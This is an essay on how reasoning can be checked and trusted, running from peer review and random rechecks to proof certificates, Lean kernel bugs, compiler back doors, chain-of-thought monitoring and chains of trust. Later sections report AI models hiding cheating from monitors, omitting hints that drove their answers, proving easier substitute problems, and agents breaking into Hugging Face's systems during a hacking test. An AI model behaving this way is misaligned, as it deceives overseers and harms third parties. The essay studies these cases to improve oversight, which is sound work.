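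Records also go out of date. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines with time. An agent can allow for this by giving old results less weight, but then it can never become very sure. If the builder plants ten errors a month and reduces the weight of all earlier results by 10% each month, the record never counts for more than 100 tests. Even if the checker never missed an error, the builder could not get the upper limit on the checker's miss rate much below 3%.

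### Minimal-trust investigations

An agent can also work through the evidence on one question until it can keep up with the experts on that narrow point. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky recommends doing this occasionally. He says 99% of what he believes rests on trust of some form, and he uses these investigations to learn whom and what to trust.

His main example comes from the early years of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, and concerns insecticide-treated bednets. The usual argument for the nets is that they cost only a few dollars each and randomised trials have shown that they prevent malaria. A Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the medical trials, concluded that the nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect.

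Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the trials behind it. He found that the researchers had worked hard to ensure people used the nets properly, sometimes visiting daily or weekly, which charities do not do. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. The nets might work less well today if people no longer used them properly, if mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide, or if there was less malaria to prevent.

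GiveWell looked for data on each of these points, read the manufacturers' product descriptions, visited distributions and asked charities for their records. Some people told its staff that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets. But in at least one case, the figures were estimates from a model built on the assumption that malaria would be lower where there were more nets, so using them to show that nets work would have been circular.

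Karnofsky concluded that people probably use their nets as intended 60–80% of the time, similar to the rate in the trials. Many nets have huge holes, but he believes the insecticide provides most of the protection. He still worried about resistance to it, and he now calls his conclusions outdated, since he last worked on the question in about 2012. He thought the case for nets held up pretty well overall. He says this is unusual at GiveWell, where most such investigations turn out to be more complicated and leave more doubt.

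The Cochrane review checked the trials well, but it did not cover whether a modern distribution resembles a trial. GiveWell spent most of its effort on the context, in the sense used earlier.

Karnofsky also uses these investigations to decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject closely, looks for people who seem to reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest. He favors people who are thoughtful, open-minded and responsive over people who simply agree with him. He admits that he may misunderstand the part he has studied, and that an expert on the subject may not have looked at that part in detail.

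Judging an expert by a few checked claims assumes that experts who are careful about the topics checked are also careful about others. Suppose half the experts in a field are careful about everything, 30% are careful only about topics that outsiders tend to examine, and 20% are careless about everything. Claims are sound 90% of the time when the expert is careful about the topic and 40% of the time when she is careless about it. An investigator checks five of an expert's claims on a popular topic and finds them all sound. The chance that she is careless about everything falls from 20% to less than 1%, but the chance that she is careful about everything rises only from 50% to 62%. Checking a hundred more claims on the same topic could not raise that chance above 62.5%, because the first two groups are equally reliable there. Finding one sound claim on a topic that outsiders rarely examine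 would raise it to 79%.

An investigator who wants to extend his trust beyond what he has examined should therefore choose some of what he examines at random. That is difficult when he understands only a few parts of the subject. But he needs little expertise to look up a quotation or citation and see whether the writer has described the source fairly. Karnofsky often does this, and is surprised by how often he finds an unfair description. A writer who quotes accurately may still reason badly, so this test is better at exposing careless experts than at identifying good ones.

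### What a novice can learn about rival experts

Many people have no time for such an investigation and no chance to plant errors. Goldman considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence he might use:

- the arguments the two experts give;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their formal credentials;
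- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests much the same questions to policy makers.

A novice usually can't test the premises of an expert's argument or judge how well they support the conclusion. But he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman thinks this inference can be reasonable, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also look well informed.

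An expert's supporters don't always add evidence that he is right. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree with him 80% of the time either way, her agreement adds nothing. A novice often can't tell how independent the experts are.

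Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because certifying bodies pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the field considers fundamental. If the field's methods are wrong, a licence shows only that the candidate has learned them.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure how biased any particular report is, since companies may also choose to sponsor research on their most promising drugs. Sometimes both experts have something to gain, and a bias that affects a whole field is even harder for an outsider to see.

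Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence, but novices rarely have access to them. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. A novice who can verify a few experts can also place some trust in the people those experts trained, although some experts teach better than others.

Goldman calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but doubts that trying to judge the experts instead will reliably give them better justified beliefs. This pessimism seems reasonable for a juror who hears two strangers for an afternoon. A court or licensing board that uses the same experts year after year is in a better position, because it can send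 them test cases with known answers and build the track records that a juror lacks.

### Raising the stakes gradually

When a checker has no track record, a relying agent can start one by trusting her with something small. The builder first asks her to check a set of garden steps. If the steps hold, he asks her to check a small footbridge, and then a larger one. If she is bad at her job, he finds out while her mistakes do little harm. The jobs must become harder as well as riskier to test her competence, because checking a hundred garden steps would only show how she does on easy cases.

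Dishonesty is more of a problem, because a dishonest checker can decide when to cheat. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and this can support long relationships without a binding contract. But Sobel also describes situations in which someone gains by exploiting the reputation they have built.

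How fast the stakes rise can affect when a checker chooses to cheat, as in this invented example. A checker earns a fee of 2% of the value of each job, and could earn another 20% by selling a pass to an author whose calculation is wrong. If she does, the builder finds out and never hires her again. A pound earned on the next job is worth 80p to her now. If she sells a pass on a job worth S, she gains 0.2S. If she waits one job while the stakes grow by a factor g, she can expect the fee and the bribe on the larger job, worth 0.8 × 0.22 × gS today, so she prefers to wait if g is above about 1.14.

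If the stakes double with each job, they rise from £10,000 to £2 million in eight steps. A dishonest checker behaves perfectly until the first £2 million job, then sells a passing verdict on it. If the stakes rise by 10% each time, she cheats on the first job, when the builder has only £10,000 at risk. But with an honest checker, the builder would need 56 steps to reach £2 million. A more patient cheat would require even slower growth, and the builder does not know how patient she is.

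A long run of good behaviour can therefore prove very little. *Reputation effects*, as *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (1989) defines them, arise when people adjust their behaviour to influence the data that others use to learn about them. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, work out which parts of a record remain informative. In their model, an agent decides in each period whether to continue behaving well or to quit for good. A strong agent always continues, while a weak one continues only if it pays. Suppose observers think the agent is strong with probability p, and that a weak agent would quit now with probability R. If the agent continues, their belief rises to

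p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − R)]

When continuing is very profitable, even a weak agent does it. The probability that a weak agent stops, R, is then zero, and seeing an agent continue doesn't change the belief that it isn't weak. If that belief, p, starts at 50% and R is 60%, seeing the agent continue raises the belief to 71%.

Gryglewicz and Kolb use "stakes" to mean the outside conditions that make continuing more or less profitable, not the amount the other party could lose. They prove that an agent gains reputation only by coming through worse conditions than any it has faced before, so the number of good periods makes no difference. In the builder's case, a checker who stayed honest through a slump, when she expected few fees and someone offered her a bribe, has given stronger evidence that she is reliable than one who passed 500 calculations correctly during a boom.

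### Unannounced rechecks

In both of these models, everyone finds out when the agent stops behaving well. But a builder who receives a false pass may not find out until the bridge fails. He can improve his chances of finding out earlier by sending a random sample of the files the first examiner has passed to a second examiner. If the first examiner isn't told which files will be rechecked, she cannot save her careful work for those. A random sample also includes hard and easy files in their usual proportions, so it gives a fairer picture of her work than a set of test cases. Regulators can back-check the auditors who inspect factories for pollution in the same way.

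Suppose the builder rechecks a share q of the passed files, and the second examiner recognises any false pass. If she catches one, the checker loses the bribe, B, and her future work, which is worth V to her. Selling a pass gains her B with probability 1 − q and costs her V with probability q, so it does not pay if

q > B / (B + V)

If her future work is worth £1 million, a recheck rate of 0.4% is enough to deter her from taking a £4,000 bribe on a £20,000 job. On a £2 million job, where the bribe is £400,000, the rate has to be about 29%. A flat rate of 10% would deter her only on jobs worth less than about £555,000. The builder should therefore recheck large jobs more often than small ones, while still choosing at random within each group.

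Random rechecks are more likely to catch a checker who sells false passes repeatedly than one who does it once. If 10% of jobs are rechecked, a checker who sells ten false passes in a year has a 65% chance that at least one will be rechecked. If she waits years and then sells one false pass on the largest job, the chance is only 10%. The builder can protect himself by always rechecking the largest job before construction starts. He would also have to do this with a checker who is about to retire, because she has little future work to lose, so the threat of a random recheck hardly deters her.

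## How reasoning is made easy for others to check

A recheck of the kind described so far takes about as much work as the first check, because the second examiner redoes the calculation from the beginning. An author or checker can reduce that work by providing more than a verdict.

### From a signature to a certificate

A bare attestation gives the builder nothing to test, so he has to take the whole check on trust.

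If the checker records what she did, the builder has to take a little less on trust. Suppose she lists the pages she went through, the loads she recalculated and the tables she took as given. She could invent the list, but its claims are specific, and the builder can test one by asking for the worksheet behind it. The list also shows him what she didn't check. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a convention for AI agents that requires every completion report to name what the agent did not verify. A builder who learns that nobody looked at the soil survey can pay for that check alone.

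If the author sets out the calculation in separate steps, the builder can have a random sample of them checked. This works less well than sampling finished files, because one wrong step can ruin a whole argument. Sampling steps will usually expose a careless author, but it can easily miss a single decisive error. If 10 of 40 steps are wrong, an examiner who checks 10 at random will find at least one error about 96% of the time. If only one step is wrong, she will find it 25% of the time.

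A certificate lets anyone recheck the whole claim with little work. Someone who claims that 8,051 is not a prime number can add that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding the factors takes some searching, but anyone can confirm them with one multiplication, and it doesn't matter who found them or why. If rechecking cost £1, the threshold rule would make it worth doing for any loss above about £100, even after the better checker had passed the claim.

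Certificates suit claims about programs and mathematics, where exact rules define what counts as correct, but nobody can write one for the strength of a riverbank.

### Proof-carrying code

A computer that runs a stranger's program takes a risk much like the builder's. Its owner can monitor the program as it runs, which slows it down, or accept only programs with a trusted company's digital signature, which is an attestation. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 paper, objects to signatures because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. In his scheme, the program's author attaches a proof that the program is safe to run. It works as follows:

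1. The computer's owner publishes a *safety policy*. It sets out which operations a program may perform, under what conditions, and what must be true when the program starts and finishes.
2. The author writes the program and adds an *invariant* for each loop, a statement that is true every time the loop comes round.
3. The author runs a *verification condition generator*, which turns the program and the policy into one logical formula. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
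4. The author proves the formula, which can be slow and difficult, and sends the program and the proof together.
5. The owner's computer generates the formula again from the program it received. A simple proof checker then tests whether the attached proof really proves that formula. If it does, the program can run at full speed as often as the owner likes.

The generator builds the formula backwards from the end of the program. For an instruction that copies the contents of memory address a into a register, the condition is

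C(this instruction) = "a is safe to read" and C(next instruction), with the contents of a in place of the register

At a branch, the rest of the program must meet its conditions on whichever path it takes. Necula's main example is a short routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its loop invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The proof must show that the invariant is true at the start, when the running total is zero, that each pass through the loop keeps it true, and that the routine ends with a result of the right type. It must also show that every address the loop reads is safe to read.

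If someone alters the program on its way to the owner, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer matches it. If the altered program still passes, it is also safe, so the owner doesn't need to know who wrote it. Necula and Lee used the method in an earlier paper, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, to let an operating system accept programs from untrusted sources without consulting a third party. IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, calls the attached proofs certificates.

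The owner must still write a sound policy and trust the software that generates the formula and checks the proof. A program can also satisfy the policy and be useless. The policy for Necula's example requires the result to be an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would pass without adding anything up.

### Proof assistants and small kernels

*Proof assistants* such as Lean and Rocq produce certificates for mathematics. A user states a theorem in a formal language and builds the proof with the help of search programs, called tactics, or of language models. The result is a *proof term*, which records every logical step. A small program called the kernel checks the proof term and accepts it only if each step follows the rules. If the kernel works properly, a faulty tactic or language model can waste the user's time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

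Rechecking proofs is fast compared with writing them. A large community has spent years building mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs competing kernels on the same tests, measures how long each takes to recheck the library. In one 2026 round, Lean's official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time and the fastest competitor took 63 seconds.

### Succinct proofs of computation

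A kernel still has to read the whole proof term. *Succinct proofs* let a checker confirm a long computation while reading only a small amount of data, with a tiny chance of missing an error.

A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows why this is possible. Suppose an author claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether

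A(Br) = Cr

This takes at most three million multiplications. The two sides always agree if C is right, and differ at least half the time if even one of its million entries is wrong. Testing twenty random columns takes at most 60 million multiplications and cuts the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. With the same number of multiplications, a checker could recompute 60,000 randomly chosen entries, and would find a single wrong entry only 6% of the time. The random columns work better because every entry of C affects the test.

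Cryptographic proofs apply a similar idea to computations in general. In a common design, the author encodes every step of the computation in polynomials that satisfy a certain equation only if all the steps are correct. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the checker can test the equation at one random point. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false equation would pass by luck less than once in 10³² tries. The author has to commit to the polynomials before learning the point, since otherwise he could choose ones that agree there. He can then calculate the point from the commitment with a scrambling function called a hash, so no checker has to send him one, and anyone can test the short certificate that results.

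Producing a cryptographic proof that a program gave a particular output takes the author far more work than running the program, so the method is worth using when many people want to check the result or when the checker has very little computing power. The checker must also trust the cryptography, which depends on certain problems being too hard for the author to solve. The proof doesn't show that the program itself is right. If a program for checking bridge designs uses the wrong formula for wind, the proof can be valid and the bridge may still be unsafe.

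### Bugs in the kernel

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. In 2026 Tristan Stérin used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for faults and found seven *soundness errors* in Rocq, each of which could be used to get a false theorem accepted. The faults were in Rocq's code and gave no reason to doubt the logic behind it. The search led developers to fix bugs in both Rocq and Lean.

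More bugs in Lean's kernel became known that July. The 22 July release notes for Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which already allowed cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

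The next bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel accepted it because it dropped unused parameters when processing certain nested definitions, and so never checked them. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. The developers posted a fix an hour after his report.

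The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, a different programming language from the official kernel's. Nanoda checked the dropped parameter, but this version had an unrelated bug that users could have fixed by updating. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where the official kernel didn't check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the language model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

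A bug outside the kernel can mislead the user too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as successfully checked. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of text.

Developers can look for bugs in a proof checker's kernel by testing it, by writing a second kernel independently or by proving mathematically that the first is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues that testing helps least with soundness bugs, because they tend to occur in cases the developer never thought to test. Another proof checker has to check the proof of correctness, and Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

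Lean's users have put most of their effort into independent kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena round tested 36 checkers, written in languages as varied as Haskell, Fortran and COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, while the official kernel rejected all 97. By the 3/n rule, its miss rate would be at most about 3%, but only for invalid proofs like those in the test set, and an attacker looks for ones that nobody has tried.

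Some of these kernels are less independent than they look. The checker lean4lean, introduced in the paper of the same name, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its developer had ported that part of the kernel's code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two probably share other bugs.

De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date, since the false disproof needed two separate bugs. According to Lean's later release notes, some kernel bugs can get past comparator unless the user also runs an external checker. A second kernel protects more against honest mistakes than against deliberate attacks. If each kernel would miss one honest mistake in a million, and their bugs are unrelated, both would miss only one in a trillion. But if an attacker needs a month per kernel to find a bug, he can find both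 in about two months, plus the time to combine them in one proof.

### Thompson's compiler

Even a kernel with flawless source code has to pass through a *compiler*, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in three stages how a compiler could contain a back door that leaves no trace in any source code.

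He began with programs that print an exact copy of their own source code. A program like this can contain any amount of extra material and reproduce that too.

The second stage relied on the C compiler itself being written in C. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to read "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so he writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler recognises "\v", so he can replace the number in the source with the symbol. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each later version inherits it from the version that compiled it.

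For the third stage, Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. The first detected the program that handles logins and made it accept a password he knew. The second detected the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces again. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete both pieces from the source. From then on, anyone could read all the source code of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong, even though the back door was still there. Thompson let some colleagues copy his compiler. They never found the back door, although they noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself.

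David Wheeler showed in 2009 how users can check a compiler against its source, although Thompson had concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. The user compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, that compiler contains only what its source describes. The second compiler can have faults, as long as none affects how it compiles this source. Independent kernels make a similar attack on proof checking harder, because an attacker would have to compromise several compilers.

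Wheeler's test makes reading the source worthwhile, but somebody still has to read it and know where it came from. In 2024, a developer found a back door in xz, a widely used compression program. Part of it was only in the release archives. One of the project's maintainers had made and signed those archives after more than two years of useful contributions. Recompiling them faithfully would have reproduced the back door.

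### The gap between the statement and what was meant

A correct proof can also prove the wrong thing. A kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether that statement expresses the original question. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. An agent who relies only on the kernel's result will not notice the substitution.

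The agent may be able to avoid most of the work by reading only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. A theorem that takes thousands of lines to prove may take only a few to state, so this is usually much easier than reading the proof, though it still takes expertise. Researchers who used language models to translate a set of formal mathematics problems from Lean into Rocq asked an expert to compare 50 translations with the originals. The expert found six discrepancies, but after inspecting them the researchers concluded that the Rocq versions still correctly expressed the problems as stated in ordinary language. Comparing two formal statements can therefore raise false alarms, which someone has to settle by checking the ordinary-language wording.

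The gap is wider for software, because a proof often concerns a simplified model of a program instead of the program that runs. In the discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, one commenter proposed writing the program in the proof assistant's own language, so that only the compiler could introduce a difference. This removes the separate model, but the author must still decide what to prove about the program and may overlook something important.

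### Arguments in ordinary language

Most reasoning has no formal statement and no kernel. Its author can still make it cheaper to check, and the footbridge calculation shows how.

If the engineer writes only that the soil will bear 200 kilopascals, the checker has to find or repeat the survey. If he names the survey and the page, she can look the figure up in a minute and see whether he read it correctly. If he calculates the load, the bending and the safety margin in separate steps, she can test one without redoing the others, and she can still accept his figure for the load even if the bending formula is wrong. If he adds that he is sure of the load but only fairly confident about the soil, she knows to check the soil first. And if he writes that the design fails with more than 400 people on the deck, the town can compare that number with the crowd it expects on a festival day.

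The last of these is missing most often. An engineer who writes that a bridge's design "should be adequate for normal use" has committed himself to almost nothing, because he can call any use that breaks the bridge abnormal.

Lumbroso distinguishes three degrees of openness to checking. A reason is *legible* if the author states it in a form others can read, *contestable* if he also states what would overturn it, and *verifiable* if the reader can compare it with what was done. The same reason can be verifiable for one reader and only contestable for another. A builder can follow the remark about 400 people and argue about festival days, but he needs an engineer to confirm the number.

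Lumbroso gives an example from his tool for freeing disk space on computers that test software. One of its settings removed the *swap file*, disk space that a computer uses when its memory runs out. Without it, a program could crash in ways that were hard to trace, and one user took a couple of days to find the cause. The recommendation in a draft record of the design decision was to turn this setting off by default and, for the same reason, to switch off a second setting, which clears stored tools. A collaborator then looked at the code and found that the second setting had been off since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew that part of the recommendation and left both the mistake and the correction in the record. The collaborator could catch the error because the recommendation relied on a stated claim about the code.

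### Testable accounts and reassuring glosses

An explanation can look like a reason but give the reader nothing to test. Suppose two AI agents each combine two conflicting versions of a program, and both report that they kept the newer one. One chose it because the older version still called a service that no longer exists. The other chose it arbitrarily and reports whatever will avoid further questions. Lumbroso's point is that the two reports can be word for word the same, even though the second is a *gloss*, which reassures the reader without accounting for what the agent did.

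To tell the two agents apart, a supervisor needs the reason for the choice and the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently. The first agent would have kept the older version if the service had still existed. The second agent could make up a condition, but the supervisor could test it. Lumbroso therefore proposes that every important decision come with such a condition. The record should also contain the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it and the agent's confidence.

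He also proposes a *reconstruction test* for these records. In his illustration, a company needs a way to keep people logged in to its phone app. The agent recommends digital tokens stored on the phone, and adds that it would switch to sessions stored on the company's server if a security review required the company to be able to log someone out immediately. The test has two parts:

- A reader who sees only the record predicts what the agent would choose if something changed. If the security review made that demand, the agent should switch. If the app's colours changed, it should not.
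- The evaluator gives the same model the original task again, with and without each change, but without the record. He then compares its choices with the predictions.

If the model keeps its choice when the security rule changes, the condition it stated may not have affected the choice, or the model may have found a way to meet the new rule with tokens. If it switches when the colours change, it may have left out a reason, or its choices may vary at random. Repeated runs would help tell these explanations apart. Nobody can test judges or engineers this way, because they would remember the case when asked to decide it again.

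The reconstruction test shows whether a record predicts an agent's choices, not whether those choices are good. An agent that reliably picks the cheapest steel, and gives price as its reason, would pass even if that steel was a bad choice. Lumbroso has not yet measured how well the test works, and he describes his own projects as self-reported illustrations.

Lumbroso's example of what happens without recorded reasons comes from criminal courts in Virginia. A tick on a form recommended some nonviolent offenders for an alternative to prison, and judges could follow or ignore it without explaining why. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Because the court did not have to record judges' reasons, the pattern appeared only in a statistical study of many cases. Lumbroso accepts that the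 study cannot show whether requiring reasons would have reduced the gap, and that people can also use reasons to excuse a decision they have already made.

### Training a model to write for a weak checker

Researchers can also train language models to produce reasoning that others can check. The best-known early attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The team, at OpenAI, used models that are now several generations old and school mathematics problems with known answers. They first found that training a model only to get answers right made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

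Their remedy was a game between a strong model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. In its *helpful* role, the prover earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and in its *sneaky* role, for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. The verifier then trained on both sets of solutions, using the known answers, and the game was repeated. Without the sneaky prover, the verifier would have trained only on accidental errors, and it might have accepted a wrong solution just because it was tidily laid out.

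Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. The human judges, who had taken no part in the training, became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. This suggests that a hurried person can often follow an argument that a small model can follow. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers.

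The judges also became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, so the game improved deception as well as explanation. A developer can release only the helpful version, but an agent relying on a clear solution from a stranger doesn't know whether its author was trained to help or to deceive. The method also needs known answers to train the verifier, so it is hard to use on questions that nobody can yet answer reliably.

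### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Many newer models write out a long *chain of thought* before they answer. A reader can check whether the answer is right by judging the argument on its merits, however the model found it. But to predict what the model will do next, or tell whether it has cheated, the reader needs the written reasoning to reflect what actually produced the answer.

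Reasoning that is easy to read often leaves out something that decided the model's answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that some models also lapse into reasoning that people can hardly follow, then return to clear prose for the answer.

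Developers can make the problem worse by training on the reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to read the reasoning of another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, and this exposed much of the cheating. But when they penalised the second model for writing about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating without stating its intentions.

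A model's written reasoning can be very informative even when it is incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. They had described their actions in plain words, and at one point wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. OpenAI had software that monitored such reasoning but had not run it on those tests. When run afterwards, the software flagged the relevant activity, and OpenAI estimated that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Long tasks like this one give a model many chances to write down its plans, while a hint in a multiple-choice question can change its answer without any written steps. Finding a plan in a model's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than finding nothing suspicious.

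### Persuasive errors

A clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong. In 2025, Kim and colleagues reported the same pattern for language models.

Such explanations lower both the reader's false alarm rate (how often he rejects correct answers) and his detection rate (how often he rejects wrong ones). Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong, and that a reader without explanations accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. About 11% of the answers he accepts are wrong. If explanations raise the two acceptance rates to 95% and 70%, he accepts more correct answers and may well feel better informed, but the share of errors among the answers he accepts rises to about 16%.

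An explanation is more useful when it gives people something to check. In work that followed the 2021 study, people made better decisions when they had examples to compare with the case in front of them. Displays of how much each feature had influenced the AI system's recommendation gave them nothing to check and did not help. Kim and colleagues found that readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to look up or could spot an inconsistency. A builder should therefore spend less time judging how well an engineer's report reads and more time checking it against the soil survey it cites.

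Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. But people also liked and trusted these designs less, so a company that chooses its software by how satisfied its checkers are may get worse checks.

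## How trust passes along chains and through groups

A builder who already has a competent report can quickly compare it with its soil survey. Finding a competent checker can be harder. If he doesn't know any, he may ask an architect he trusts and hire the checker she recommends. He then relies on the architect's judgment of the checker as well as the checker's judgment of the bridge.

### Whether trust is transitive

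A relation is *transitive* if it carries over from one link to the next, as "taller than" does. If trust were transitive, A would trust C whenever A trusted B and B trusted C. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object that B could then add to what A takes on trust without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives an example. Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, and he recommends Carol, who has always serviced his car well. But Carol takes extra trouble over Bob's car because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was honest and was right to trust Carol with his own car, but his experience was a poor guide to how she treats other customers.

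In another of his examples, adapted from the 1997 paper, Carol keeps the only spare copy of Bob's secret computer key, and has to destroy it when someone threatens to shut her down. She then asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this message means that the key is gone, but Alice takes it literally. Alice can't rely on Bob's trust in Carol, because she doesn't know how Bob would interpret what Carol says. Bob hasn't betrayed Alice's trust either, since he has told her nothing.

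Christianson separates trust from reliance, and only reliance passes along a chain. If Bob certifies software based on Carol's tests, Alice relies on Carol when she uses it, even if she has never heard of Carol. But if the tests are public and Alice has the skill to rerun them, she doesn't need to trust Bob or Carol. She also wouldn't need to trust the people who passed on a certificate, but anyone who passes on an attestation could have misunderstood it or made it up.

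Long chains can also spread trust further than anyone intended. Computers often get one another's public keys, which they use to check digital signatures, from a hierarchy of authorities. In Christianson's example, a user asks her local authority for a stranger's key. The local authority asks a central one, which asks the stranger's local authority. The user has to assume that each authority is right to trust the next. Since any user may need any other user's key, everyone ends up trusting every authority.

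In the mailing-list discussion *Five Theses on Security Protocols*, Williams (2010) recommends using transitive trust only to get direct trust started, or on a small scale such as within a company. The builder could follow this advice by first giving the recommended checker a set of garden steps to check, then judging her on her own record.

### Trust in work and trust in referrals

The architect's recommendation depends on a different skill from her drawings. Trust in her judgement of other people is called *referral trust*, and she may deserve much less of it than she deserves for her own work.

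Recommending a checker is a way of checking the checker, so the same formulas apply. Suppose half the checkers in a town are good, and the builder asks a friend who is an excellent engineer but is easily impressed by confident people. She would recommend 80% of the good checkers and 70% of the bad ones. A checker she recommends has a 53% chance of being good, hardly better than the 50% chance for one picked at random. A retired engineer who can no longer do the calculations might still recommend 80% of the good checkers and only 10% of the bad ones. His recommendation would raise the chance to 89%.

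The builder therefore needs a record of the friend's recommendations, which takes longer to compile than a record of her work. Each recommendation counts as one result, and he may need dozens of jobs to find out whether it was good.

In *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, Alfano describes three requirements for trust through a middleman. The builder must trust the middleman on the relevant subject, the middleman must trust the checker on it, and the builder must trust the middleman's judgement about who is trustworthy. If the builder later meets the checker and loses confidence in her, he may start to doubt the middleman too.

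Alfano thinks that trust in someone's work gives some support to trust in their referrals. Pianists are better than most people at judging pianists, and doctors at judging doctors. He also argues that someone who wishes you well is unlikely to send you to a person they expect to betray you. These are reasonable grounds to start with a competent friend, but she isn't necessarily a good judge of honesty, and the garage example shows that she can mislead you even when she is skilled and means well. A middleman who *vouches* for the checker, by accepting responsibility if the checker fails, also gives the builder some assurance.

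Overcoming Bias' *The transitivity of trust* observes that people trust friends of friends less than multiplying the odds would suggest. If you think a friend has a 1% chance of letting you down, you treat her friend as having well over a 2% chance. This caution makes sense, because the 1% measures how well she keeps your secrets, not how well she chooses friends.

### How errors build up along a chain

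Claims also pass along chains of work. A surveyor measures the riverbank, one engineer calculates the load, another sizes the beams, a draughtsman draws them and a workshop cuts the steel. If a mistake by any of them ruins the bridge, and each gets it right 95% of the time independently of the others, the bridge is sound with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

With 20 such steps, the probability falls to 36%.

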